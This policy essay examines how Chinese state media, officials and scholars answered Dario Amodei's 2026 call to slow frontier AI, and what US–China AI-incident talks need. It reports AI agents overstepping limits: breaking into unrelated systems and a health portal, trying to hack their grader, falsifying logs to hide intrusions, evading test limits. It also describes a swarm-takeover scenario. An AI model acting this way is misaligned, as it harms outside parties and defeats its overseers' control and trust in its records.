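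At least one mainland scholar began from that problem the same summer. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), published on the website of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, opens with 19 unauthorised actions that the British institute recorded in tests of agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Dong writes that the tests caused no known harm, and treats the actions as a sign of how hard it is to keep increasingly capable systems under control rather than as a reason to attack the two American companies.

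## September 2026: the answers to Dario Amodei's call to slow down

Dong wrote about AI agents that exceed their instructions. The same problem was one reason Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 asking the whole industry to slow down. He had in mind the July break-in at Hugging Face, a worse case than the British tests. Chinese newspapers and ministries answered him within two days and said much more about his passages on China than about the agents.

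### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems now help build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face also alarmed him. They attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

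Amodei thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive or cheat in any serious way, and he compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave, and researchers can find out why. He therefore believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, if laboratories spent the time on alignment. He doesn't want them to stop training models.

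His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, much the same access as its employees have, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
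3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

For the third step, Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and the highest is a full pause. Just below a pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he models on SALT, the American–Soviet agreements that capped missiles. The writer objects that outsiders could not check such a limit, a problem that a safety treaty also faces. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 exempted underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance.

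### The clauses about China

Amodei writes that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead would mean "grave danger for the United States and the world", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. He asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He also wants Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips targeted that use two months later. He also calls for action against distillation and for better security at AI companies to prevent the theft of model weights, which would let a thief run a model without paying to train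 it.

He had explained the chip and distillation measures in a letter of 27 July, which the Brazilian report *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) summarises. He argued that powerful chips could allow the Chinese Communist Party or another authoritarian government to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own citizens with extreme severity. China makes few such chips itself, and more computing power generally produces better models, so China could not overtake the United States without American chips. Because distillation takes much less computing than training a model from scratch, it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow, which partly defeats the chip controls.

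The September essay adds that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the American lead shrinks. Amodei accepts that the democracies can slow down only as far as that lead allows. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes him as caught between moving too fast for safety and slowing so much that China gains the advantage.

In May 2026, Anthropic had set out two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. The company argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules, and that their main task was "to avoid squandering our advantage" in computing power. It warned of an authoritarian victory achieved with American computing power. By September, Amodei also treated the lead as time that American companies could spend on safety.

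### "Cold War playbook"

Global Times replied on Sunday 13 September in about 400 words, beginning by mocking the essay as a plea for "anti-over-competition" in the AI industry. The odd phrase probably translates *fan neijuan* (反内卷), Beijing's slogan against ruinous price wars among Chinese companies, so a Chinese reader would see an American executive asking for relief from his competitors.

They grant that the essay looks like a "rational statement" about global security, but say that a close reading reveals a hidden agenda. They call it a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of measures to contain China, and list the ban on chips and chip-making equipment, the crackdown on distillation and the protection of model weights. They write that Amodei would first choke off China to widen the technological gap, and only then negotiate with Beijing, on conditions, about slowing down.

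The writers then agree with Amodei about the danger. They say AI has brought security risks, ethical concerns and "the danger of technological runaway", which they call challenges for all of humanity. But they accuse him of turning a technical matter into a political one. They say his real purpose is to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of the global governance of AI, in the manner of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies for chips and AI.

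They conclude that trying to control the pace of AI without China is now pointless, because China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI and nobody can exclude it any longer. Attempting to do so, they write, would "only significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control".

The article is at level 3 of the scale because its writers accept loss of control as a real danger and use it as an argument against containment, but ask nothing of Beijing. *Global Times* went further here than in its response to Biden's chip rule, where it didn't mention catastrophe. Amodei's subject may explain some of the difference, since an essay about runaway AI is hard to answer without mentioning the danger. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) points out that Beijing makes the rest of the argument about other subjects too. When foreigners criticise its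 military spending, it also answers that China threatens nobody and that Washington wants to hold it back.

*China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a wire report in The Straits Times, calls the text an editorial, as does NPR. An editorial would state the newspaper's own position, but foreign outlets use the word loosely. Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*, for example, applies it to a *Global Times* news article in which a reporter quotes outside experts.

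### Does the essay say what its critics report?

The *Global Times* writers describe the containment measures accurately, and even leave out the ones on smuggling and foreign data centres. But the agenda was never hidden, since Anthropic had argued in May for keeping the lead and Amodei had argued in July for chip controls. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

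The charge that Amodei would choke China first and negotiate later is half right. He says the steps can happen in any order, so his plan doesn't require Washington to wait for a wider gap before talking to Beijing. But there is no agreement yet, and he wants to tighten the existing controls straight away. A Chinese official could fairly expect the new restrictions to arrive long before the talks produced anything.

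*Global Times* is wrong that Amodei wants to keep China out of AI governance, because his third step is meant to bring it in. The paper could have made a better argument against his second step. If American and other democratic companies agree on standards and speed limits among themselves, China would later have to accept rules it had no part in writing. *China Daily* came closer to this objection when it complained of a "club" without China.

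*Global Times* left out that Amodei committed his own company to letting inspectors in, and that a real attack by AI agents prompted him to write the essay. These omissions matter more than any misquotation because they remove most of the evidence that his fear might be sincere.

The Decoder, a German technology site, had already used the phrase "Cold War playbook" in a headline about an essay Amodei published in June. Many people outside China had read him that way before Beijing's newspapers did.

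### The ministries and the quarrel over distillation

On Monday 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay. He said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interest. He also wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive development together. Guo did not repeat the newspaper's phrase about the Cold War. He named no danger from AI, so his statement is at level 1.

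In Guo's statement, "fearmongering" could mean spreading fear of China or of AI. NPR took him to be objecting to Amodei's warnings about China. Two days later *Global Times* presented the same words as a reply to the "slow down" narrative, which makes him sound as if he were objecting to fear of AI. NPR's reading fits the rest of the statement better.

The commerce ministry also criticised the essay, according to Stan. It was already in a dispute with Washington over distillation. A few days before the essay appeared, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models such as Claude and GPT. American officials named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, ABC Color reported. The ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused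 Washington of a double standard and of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". This reply does not concern catastrophe, so it is also at level 1.

Distillation is indeed common, since companies often train a small, cheap model on the answers of their own large one. The dispute is about using another company's model against its wishes. In its answer, the ministry does not address Anthropic's more specific charge that Alibaba affiliates ran millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts. But Amodei's reasoning in July goes well beyond fraud. If distillation is a threat because it lets China do more with fewer chips, it would remain a threat even if every Chinese user had an honest account and paid the full price. On that point, the ministry is right that Washington and Anthropic are defending a lead as well as enforcing rules.

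### Commercial motives

*China Daily* also questioned Amodei's commercial motives, though it ended by calling for cooperation. Two experts made the same charge in detail in the *Global Times* article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which the *People's Daily* website reprinted on 14 September.

One of them, the telecommunications commentator Xiang Ligang, said Amodei contradicts himself when he says that pacing AI will require China's help but also wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. Liu Shaoshan, who heads research on robots with AI at an institute in Shenzhen, explained how talk of a Chinese threat could make money. Once people believe that AI will decide national security or even the future of civilisation, he said, they stop seeing an AI company as an ordinary business and treat it as "strategic infrastructure".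 This gives the company political importance, keeps competitors out and raises its stock market value. Neither Xiang nor Liu discusses a catastrophe, so their remarks are at level 1.

American critics say similar things. Karpf (2026), who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company had made a profit two quarters in a row, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and put its possible market at 30 trillion dollars. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and in his headline he says that Amodei in particular should not set the pace.

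Amodei helps these critics when he writes in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A leading company has an obvious interest in an agreement that preserves its lead. The New Indian Express recalls the economist George Stigler's old argument that regulated industries usually acquire the regulation for themselves.

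But a commercial motive is not evidence about whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Amodei could be right about the danger and also profit from the remedy. A company that had invented the danger would also have reason not to want inspectors with an employee's access, because they would be well placed to discover the invention. Anthropic had already proposed that the leading laboratories slow or pause the training of frontier models together. Fudan University had summarised that earlier proposal and noted how strictly the company had limited it.

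### Two expert pieces, two days apart

Late on 14 September *Global Times* published its most substantial reply, Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). Chen starts from Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and argues that a winner would be no safer, using evidence from the American companies. Anthropic had reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It had also described how people tried to misuse Claude for cyberattacks, biological work and weapons. OpenAI had said that its GPT-6 Astra reached the level of cyber ability classed as critical under the company's safety rules.

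Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that Washington's wish to contain China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside. He said a winner-takes-all approach would leave the major powers without basic coordination as the technology speeds up. This is a better argument than the one about a hidden agenda, because it is true whatever Amodei's motives were. A model that escapes control in California could harm a Chinese hospital even if the United States is ahead in AI.

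Chen's article is at level 3, because its case against the race depends on dangers that even the winner can't escape. All the incidents in it are American, and it doesn't mention any failure of a Chinese model. The experts it quotes describe Chinese regulation as already keeping pace with the industry.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published on 16 September, takes almost the opposite view of the danger from the previous piece. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had just said that a moratorium would lose the competitive edge to China. Qi's experts answer that Amodei and his American opponents both want to contain China, Amodei by slowing everybody down and his opponents by developing AI faster. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, calls the talk of runaway AI a "packaged narrative" that protects investors whose huge spending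 has not yet produced an overwhelming lead.

Li's explanation is hard to reconcile with what *Global Times* had already published. On 13 September the newspaper said that technological runaway was a challenge for all humanity, and on 14 September that OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents proved shared risks were real. On 16 September it said that runaway AI was an excuse. A newspaper can quote people who disagree, but no expert in Qi's article disputes Li's account or says whether the incidents happened. The article mentions catastrophic risk only to dismiss it. This passing mention puts the article at level 2, though its tone is closer to level 1.

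Ma Jihua, a technology analyst who appears in both articles, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it continues at full speed. Amodei hopes outside evaluators can solve this problem, since a company will slow down more readily if someone can check whether its competitors are doing the same. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. This would help show whether the company had slowed down, but it is not itself a slowdown.

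Qi also cites Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for the gap between the best American and Chinese models as proof that Americans have reason to be nervous. A gap that small is also a problem for Amodei's plan, which depends on the US having enough of a lead to slow down.

### How much time does a lead buy?

Amodei wants an extra year or two. The table shows how much delay the United States could gain if it slowed its laboratories to half speed with a lead of three months, the upper end of Graylin's estimate for mid-2026. The speeds are invented for illustration. "Delay" means how much later the Americans would reach a given level of ability than at full speed.

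| What China does | Chinese speed | American lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 100% | 6 months | 3 months |
| Carries on, but chip controls slow it | 75% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Agrees to slow down too | 50% | Indefinitely | 12 months after two years, and rising |

In the first row the delay equals the original lead, however sharply the Americans slow down. Even the nine-month lag that Ahmed thought possible after the November chip rule would gain only nine months. The second row supports Amodei's case for controls, because China takes longer to catch up if it progresses more slowly. But to gain a full year from a three-month lead, the controls would have to cut the speed of Chinese progress by more than a third. The delay keeps growing only in the third row, which requires Beijing's consent.

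The calculation may be unfair to Amodei, because the American lead could last longer than the table suggests. Chinese companies learn from American research and, if the accusations are true, from American models, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Better protection against distillation and theft would strengthen this effect.

On the other hand, a country with a lead may decide not to use it to slow down. Trump wants to keep the American lead, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took over. Amodei conceded in November that a company in front speeds up the whole field. He argues that it can also pull the others towards better safety practices, but a lead makes people safer only if that effect outweighs the acceleration. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported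 that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

Other critics question why a lead should matter so much. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and a critic of Anthropic's assumptions about China, argued in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rose in past industrial revolutions mainly by spreading general technologies such as electricity through their economies, and less by inventing them first. If AI works the same way, a lead of a few months in developing it will matter little, so a Chinese lead would be less dangerous and an American one less valuable. Amodei would have to reply that AI that improves itself is unlike electricity, which nobody can yet test.

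Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on. But he finds the "grave danger" more asserted than demonstrated, because Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, Bauschard asks why Americans should expect to control it, which is an awkward question for Amodei because he fears losing control of his own company's products.

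### Does shutting China out raise the risk?

*Global Times* says that exclusion would raise the risk of loss of control, but the only reason it gives is the phrase "trial-and-error costs". Presumably it means that Chinese laboratories would repeat mistakes others had already made. This is plausible if exclusion keeps them from hearing about accidents abroad or how to prevent them, but much less plausible if it means denying them chips. A laboratory with fewer chips trains fewer large models and so has fewer chances to build one that escapes control, although it may also have less computing power for testing the models it does build.

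Washington could deny China the best American chips and still share incident reports and testing methods with it. Amodei supports such sharing, but according to The New Indian Express, he devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to giving Beijing incident data.

The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model of a race between two players, from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubts about whether the prize exists. For some values both players pause, for others both race, and for others they face something like a stag hunt. In the remaining case, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the other player sprints to catch up. In the newspaper's view, Amodei describes Subversion, and it reports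 that the way out is for the player behind to see catastrophe as worse, rather than for its chip supply to be cut.

The finding concerns what the trailing player wants. It doesn't show that chip controls are useless, because they are meant to limit what that player can do, and a Chinese laboratory that wanted to sprint might be unable to without chips. But the model does suggest that controls won't produce the consent in the third row of the table. Data about near-disasters might, because Beijing has more reason to slow down if it believes that it, too, could lose control.

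Controls could even make that consent harder to get. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told NPR that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like if Washington also restricts China's computing power. The two countries could agree on narrow dangers, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, while competing over everything else. A limit on the pace of AI would be harder to agree on, because China would have to accept second place while Washington has promised to keep it there.

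Amodei's language adds to the difficulty. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to The Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser complained that Amodei calls China "authoritarian" and "militarily existential", then expects it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though the study did not cover political leaders. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an earlier essay by Amodei, the AI safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz shares Amodei's support for export controls but thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely.

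### Charles Mok's reading

On 17 September, Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator, published *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) in his own newsletter. It begins with Jacob Coxon resigning from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay and warning that AI could cause human extinction. Mok writes that the talk of slowing down is as much about competition between the United States and China and the political impasse in Washington as about how little even the best experts know about AI.

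Mok therefore agrees with *Global Times* that rivalry with China shapes the American debate, but he doesn't conclude that the danger is a pretext. Li Yong argues that companies have packaged the fear of runaway AI for investors, while Mok allows that people may be frightened because they don't understand what they are building. His post is at least at level 2, since his story starts with extinction and his explanation includes ignorance about AI.

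The impasse he describes was plain that week. Johnson said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and that the companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that might let China overtake the United States. The American government had rejected much of Amodei's plan before Chinese officials had to say whether they would join it. Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September.

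## Commentary on the US–China talks about AI safety, 2025–2026

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026, and their governments agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Eleven days earlier, *Global Times* had called Amodei's plan for slowing AI a "Cold War playbook". American writers had been asking for official cooperation for at least a year, and a scholar at Tsinghua University had proposed much the same channel.

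### American calls for cooperation

In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a *New York Times* column of September 2025, Thomas Friedman argued that AI would force the two countries to compete and cooperate at the same time. He expects everything from toasters to pacemakers to contain AI that is always connected and collecting data. An American might hesitate to accept the world's best artificial hip if it came from China and kept learning about its owner's body. Every product would arouse the suspicion that TikTok does now. Friedman joked to economists in Beijing that by 2030 America would sell China only soybeans and buy only soy sauce in return. He also fears criminals with powerful AI, and machines that pursue goals of their own.

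His remedy comes from Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. Every AI device would contain a "trust adjudicator", which would check each action before the device carried it out. It would apply the country's written laws first and, where no law exists, widely shared beliefs such as honesty and respect for life. Mundie and his colleagues have tried to teach a language model such beliefs with 200 fables from two countries. American and Chinese negotiators would work out the details in three groups, on technology, law and diplomacy. Other countries would have to comply if they wanted to connect their AI systems.

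It is hard to see who would check the referee. Both governments already suspect foreign chips and programs of containing back doors, and a component that can block anything a device does would be a good place to hide one. National laws also differ most on the issues that divide the two governments. A referee that applied Chinese law to a Chinese phone, for example, would have to enforce censorship. Friedman avoids this problem by using theft and murder as his examples.

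Mundie, who takes part in talks between American and Chinese experts, told Friedman that the Chinese often seem far more worried about AI's downsides than many people in American industry and government. If he is right, opinion pages in China are a poor guide to what Chinese experts fear.

*China Daily* printed a more modest American proposal on 24 November 2025. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, sorts dangers by whether they cross borders. Each country can deal with local accidents, such as a self-driving car crash in Shenzhen, under its own laws. But a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers everyone, wherever its developers work. For this second kind of danger, Castro wants the two countries to keep separate laws but share incident reports, compare test results and hold joint "red-team" exercises, in which researchers attack a model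 to find out how people could misuse it.

Castro says that none of this requires trust, only technical competence and coordination. That is true of comparing test methods but less true of joint red-teaming, because others could use a record of how researchers got a model to help with a weapon to do the same. He cites as precedent the joint work by American and Soviet scientists on reactor safety and on securing nuclear material. But the main laboratory programme on nuclear material began only in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it is weak evidence of what rivals will do.

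Castro's article is at level 4 of the scale because its argument depends on dangers that cross borders and the joint tests would cover Chinese models too. He later argued that American chip controls had backfired, but he doesn't mention the controls in this article.

It is unclear whether any Chinese or Hong Kong writer answered Friedman or Castro directly. Xiao Qian, the Chinese scholar who has written most fully on the same question, mentions neither of them but disagrees with Castro about trust.

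### Xiao Qian's case against racing

Xiao is vice-dean of Tsinghua's Institute of AI International Governance and also writes for CISS, Fu Ying's centre. On 13 May 2026, as Trump prepared to visit Beijing, Xiao asked both governments to put AI safety on the agenda beside tariffs and chips, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao's undated essay for CISS, explains at more length why the idea of a race is dangerous.

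Xiao argues that in a race, speed comes first, laboratories become less open, and cooperation on reducing risk becomes a lower priority. This is plausible, and Fu had said much the same in Paris about Chinese developers. But Xiao gives no example of a company in either country that cut a safety test short to stay ahead, so the claim rests on general reasoning.

Racing also makes sharing information look suspect. An engineer who tells foreign colleagues about a fault in a model is telling a competitor where that model is weak, and a politician who proposes cooperation can look like they are giving up an advantage. Each country then repeats the other's research and may miss dangers the other has already found.

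Xiao adds that a government in a race tends to see even a rival's precautions as hostile moves. An American official could say the same of Beijing, because Washington has defended its chip controls partly as a precaution against dangerous models, and Chinese newspapers treat them as an attack on China's development. Xiao doesn't discuss this objection, and in the May article asks only Washington for "a shift in mindset".

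The most original point in the argument is that an accidental AI failure may look exactly like a deliberate attack to outsiders. The cause could be a technical error, biased data, an invented answer or an unexpected interaction with another system. Because AI acts fast, officials also have less time to find out what happened.

Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic, which sets these articles apart from the treaty proposals in the *South China Morning Post*. The essay proposes smaller steps:

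- Experts exchange methods for testing whether a model is safe.
- Officials rehearse what they would do if a system failed and the other government misread the failure.
- Both countries agree on what their technical terms mean.
- The governments set up a way to communicate about AI incidents, especially when nobody is sure who caused them.

Each step would build a little trust. Xiao considers the lack of trust the main obstacle, but Castro thinks the work can go ahead without it.

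The essay barely reaches level 4. Its argument depends on the danger and its proposals apply equally to both governments, but none of them would stop a laboratory from building a risky model. The May article is at level 3 because it calls on Washington to change its attitude and says China has already shown that it is open to dialogue. It also mentions that Chinese and American experts have quietly discussed loss of control over AI for years in "Track II" dialogues, which are meetings of scholars and scientists who do not represent their governments. Those discussions fit Mundie's impression that the Chinese are worried about AI's downsides.

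### How a mistake could look like an attack

An incident that CNN reported on 19 September 2026 shows how the danger Xiao describes could arise. According to CCTV's *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a programme broadcast on 5 October, American forces patrolling international waters received a report that a merchant ship was carrying nuclear material and prepared to stop and board it. At the last moment, officers rechecked the report and discovered that an intelligence analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had got the ship's cargo wrong.

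Suppose the ship had been Chinese and the officers had not looked again. Armed Americans board it and find no nuclear material. Beijing knows only that the American military has seized a Chinese ship on the high seas under a false accusation. A few hours later Washington explains that a chatbot made a mistake. The explanation is true, but a government that had boarded the ship to test China's reaction might say the same thing. Meanwhile the Chinese navy may have sent a warship, and American commanders have to interpret its arrival.

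How much the explanation helps depends on what Beijing believed beforehand. Let *p* be the probability Beijing first assigns to a deliberate provocation, and *q* the probability that a government guilty of one would send the same explanation. An innocent government always sends it. After receiving it, Beijing should put the probability of a provocation at *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). All the figures in the table are invented. There, *q* is 80% for an apology alone and 10% for an apology backed by technical records, because records are harder to fake.

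| Beijing's view beforehand | Before any message | After an apology | After an apology with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake and provocation equally likely | 50% | 44% | 9% |
| Provocation very likely | 90% | 88% | 47% |

An apology alone does almost nothing to convince a government that an incident was a mistake. Records help a good deal, but a government that begins with deep distrust still thinks a provocation about as likely as a mistake. Xiao is therefore right that trust matters, and Castro is right that technical evidence can partly substitute for it.

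Washington might not want to hand over the records, since they would reveal how its military uses AI. In some accidents the records would also be unreliable, and an honest government could pass on false ones without knowing it. VOA reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In August, Xiao reused the title of the earlier essay for another article, *Beyond the AI race* (2026), published by a think tank run by *China Daily*. Despite its title, the article begins with Moonshot's Kimi K3 as proof that China is now one of the world's leading AI powers. It then describes two visions of the future. In one, governments treat AI as a strategic asset and protect it with export controls and alliances. In the other, countries share it as a "global public good" through open models and training.

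China's contribution to the second vision includes a World AI Cooperation Organization, announced at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Beijing also promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries. These offers may help governments with few engineers and little computing power. Xiao presents them as the alternative to rivalry, but a country can train foreign engineers and still rush its best models to market, so the offers do nothing about the danger that racing leads laboratories to neglect safety.

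Alex Capri complains that Beijing talks about safety at the United Nations while promoting Chinese standards and companies. His complaint applies to the new organization too, since an engineer who learns on Chinese models will probably go on using them. The organization could also weaken the central role that Xiao wants the United Nations to have in AI governance, because a country that dislikes a proposal in one body could take it to the other. Xiao's article doesn't explain how the two bodies would divide the work, or whether the new organization could inspect a model.

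The article does mention loss of control, cyberattacks, biological misuse and military instability, and says no country can manage them alone. But it says openly that while much of the international debate is about such risks, China has "consistently highlighted" digital inequality and access to AI. It concludes that AI should be judged by how widely its benefits are shared. That conclusion does not depend on the dangers, so the article is at level 2. In May the same writer gave far more space to biology, hacking and accidents. The occasion probably explains much of the difference, since the August article celebrates a Chinese conference, while the May article was meant to get a subject onto a summit's agenda.

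### The agreement in Washington

The September talks began in New York as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *中美同意建立AI对话机制* (2026), a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks. The two governments had already held a separate dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

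The R Street Institute complained that Beijing sent non-technical representatives to the earlier talks. Both governments have since put economic officials in charge. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent have the authority to make commitments, but they also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could easily delay the safety talks.

After the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a China–US dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

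When a reporter asked about the new term, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it valued the American position and respected the American wording. *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) neither confirms nor denies that Xi agreed to the change. CCTV continued to write "artificial intelligence". The disagreement over the name is harmless, but it shows that the governments could not describe even a short agreement in the same way. Xiao had asked them to settle their vocabulary for this reason.

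On 26 September Trump said he didn't want to merge American and Chinese AI programmes and wanted to keep the American lead.

### State media after the summit

On 27 September the account Yuyuan Tantian explained the wording of Xi's statement at the White House that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to "develop AI well and manage it well" (发展好、管控好). The writer pointed out that in other areas the leaders had mostly spoken of strengthening cooperation or dialogue, but here Xi had named two tasks. The first was about technical progress and shared benefits, and the second was about misuse, malicious use and loss of control. The writer concluded that the two countries needed to "fight side by side" (并肩作战), as they had on climate change.

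Four weeks earlier, the same account had accused Anthropic of the "American disease". The September post acknowledges the danger without using it to attack American policy, which is unusual for a state media text. In Lianhe Zaobao's summary, however, the post proposes nothing specific for either country to do. It fits best at level 2, although loss of control is more prominent in it than in most articles at that level.

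In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a guest article for *Beijing Review*, the Brazilian social scientist Edemilson Paraná (2026) calls the rivalry a technological security dilemma, in which each country's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Washington then sees Chinese advances as a reason for more restrictions. The rivalry can escalate even if neither government wants it to. Paraná adds that talk of a race can create one, as it can in Babic and Wong's stag hunt.

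Paraná writes that American companies use competition with China to argue for data centres and light regulation, but also that their concerns reflect "a real technological rivalry". He values the new talks because they could stop escalation between governments, which is the danger he emphasizes. He says little in that argument about machines escaping control.

On 5 October, CCTV's review of foreign news, *World Weekly* (世界周刊), gave an unusual amount of time to the risk of an AI catastrophe. It featured Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI, who said no country wants AI to take over, and Yoshua Bengio, who had warned the United Nations Security Council about catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. The programme quoted Jacob Coxon's claim that some AI developers sincerely think the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It also cited a YouGov poll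 in which 50% of respondents feared that AI might lead to human extinction.

The programme compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Moscow and Washington, an idea it took from Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy. The American and Soviet governments opened that line in August 1963, after struggling to reach each other quickly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Despite its name, the line carried encrypted written messages, which left no doubt about who had sent them. But an AI incident would also raise the question of who or what had acted, which a secure line can't settle.

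Halfway through, the programme returns to the subject of American hegemony. On 29 September six American technology companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump, and CCTV cites unnamed analysts who think the real purpose of such light regulation is to protect American dominance. It then says Washington refuses multilateral cooperation and keeps China out to preserve its monopoly. Yet the programme began by reporting that Washington had just agreed to regular talks with China. All the accidents it describes are American, and it doesn't mention that Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test in August.

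The programme is at level 3. It takes loss of control seriously and ends by appealing to both countries, but it criticises only American policy and presents China's approach as the answer.

### Did the tone change?

On 16 September, *Global Times* quoted an expert who called runaway AI a "packaged narrative" for investors. Less than three weeks later, CCTV treated fear of runaway AI as a reason for China and the United States to work together. The tone of "side by side" is also much different from that of "Cold War playbook".

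Xi's speech is a more likely cause of the change than new evidence about AI. Once he had told Trump in public that the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI, state media could discuss loss of control as his subject, and could hardly call it an American excuse. The Hugging Face attack and the arguments about it were already known when *Global Times* made its accusations. The evidence changed a little after that, when OpenAI apologised to the Australian government on 28 September because one of its agents had broken into a health data portal in June.

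The newspapers were also responding to different events. In mid-September they were answering an American executive who wanted tighter chip controls, and at the end of the month they were explaining an agreement that Xi had made. CCTV still made the accusation of hegemony, and the dispute over chips soon returned, so the change does not show that the editors had become more worried about AI.

### What the incident channel needs

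Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, for example if an AI accidentally shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both presidents.

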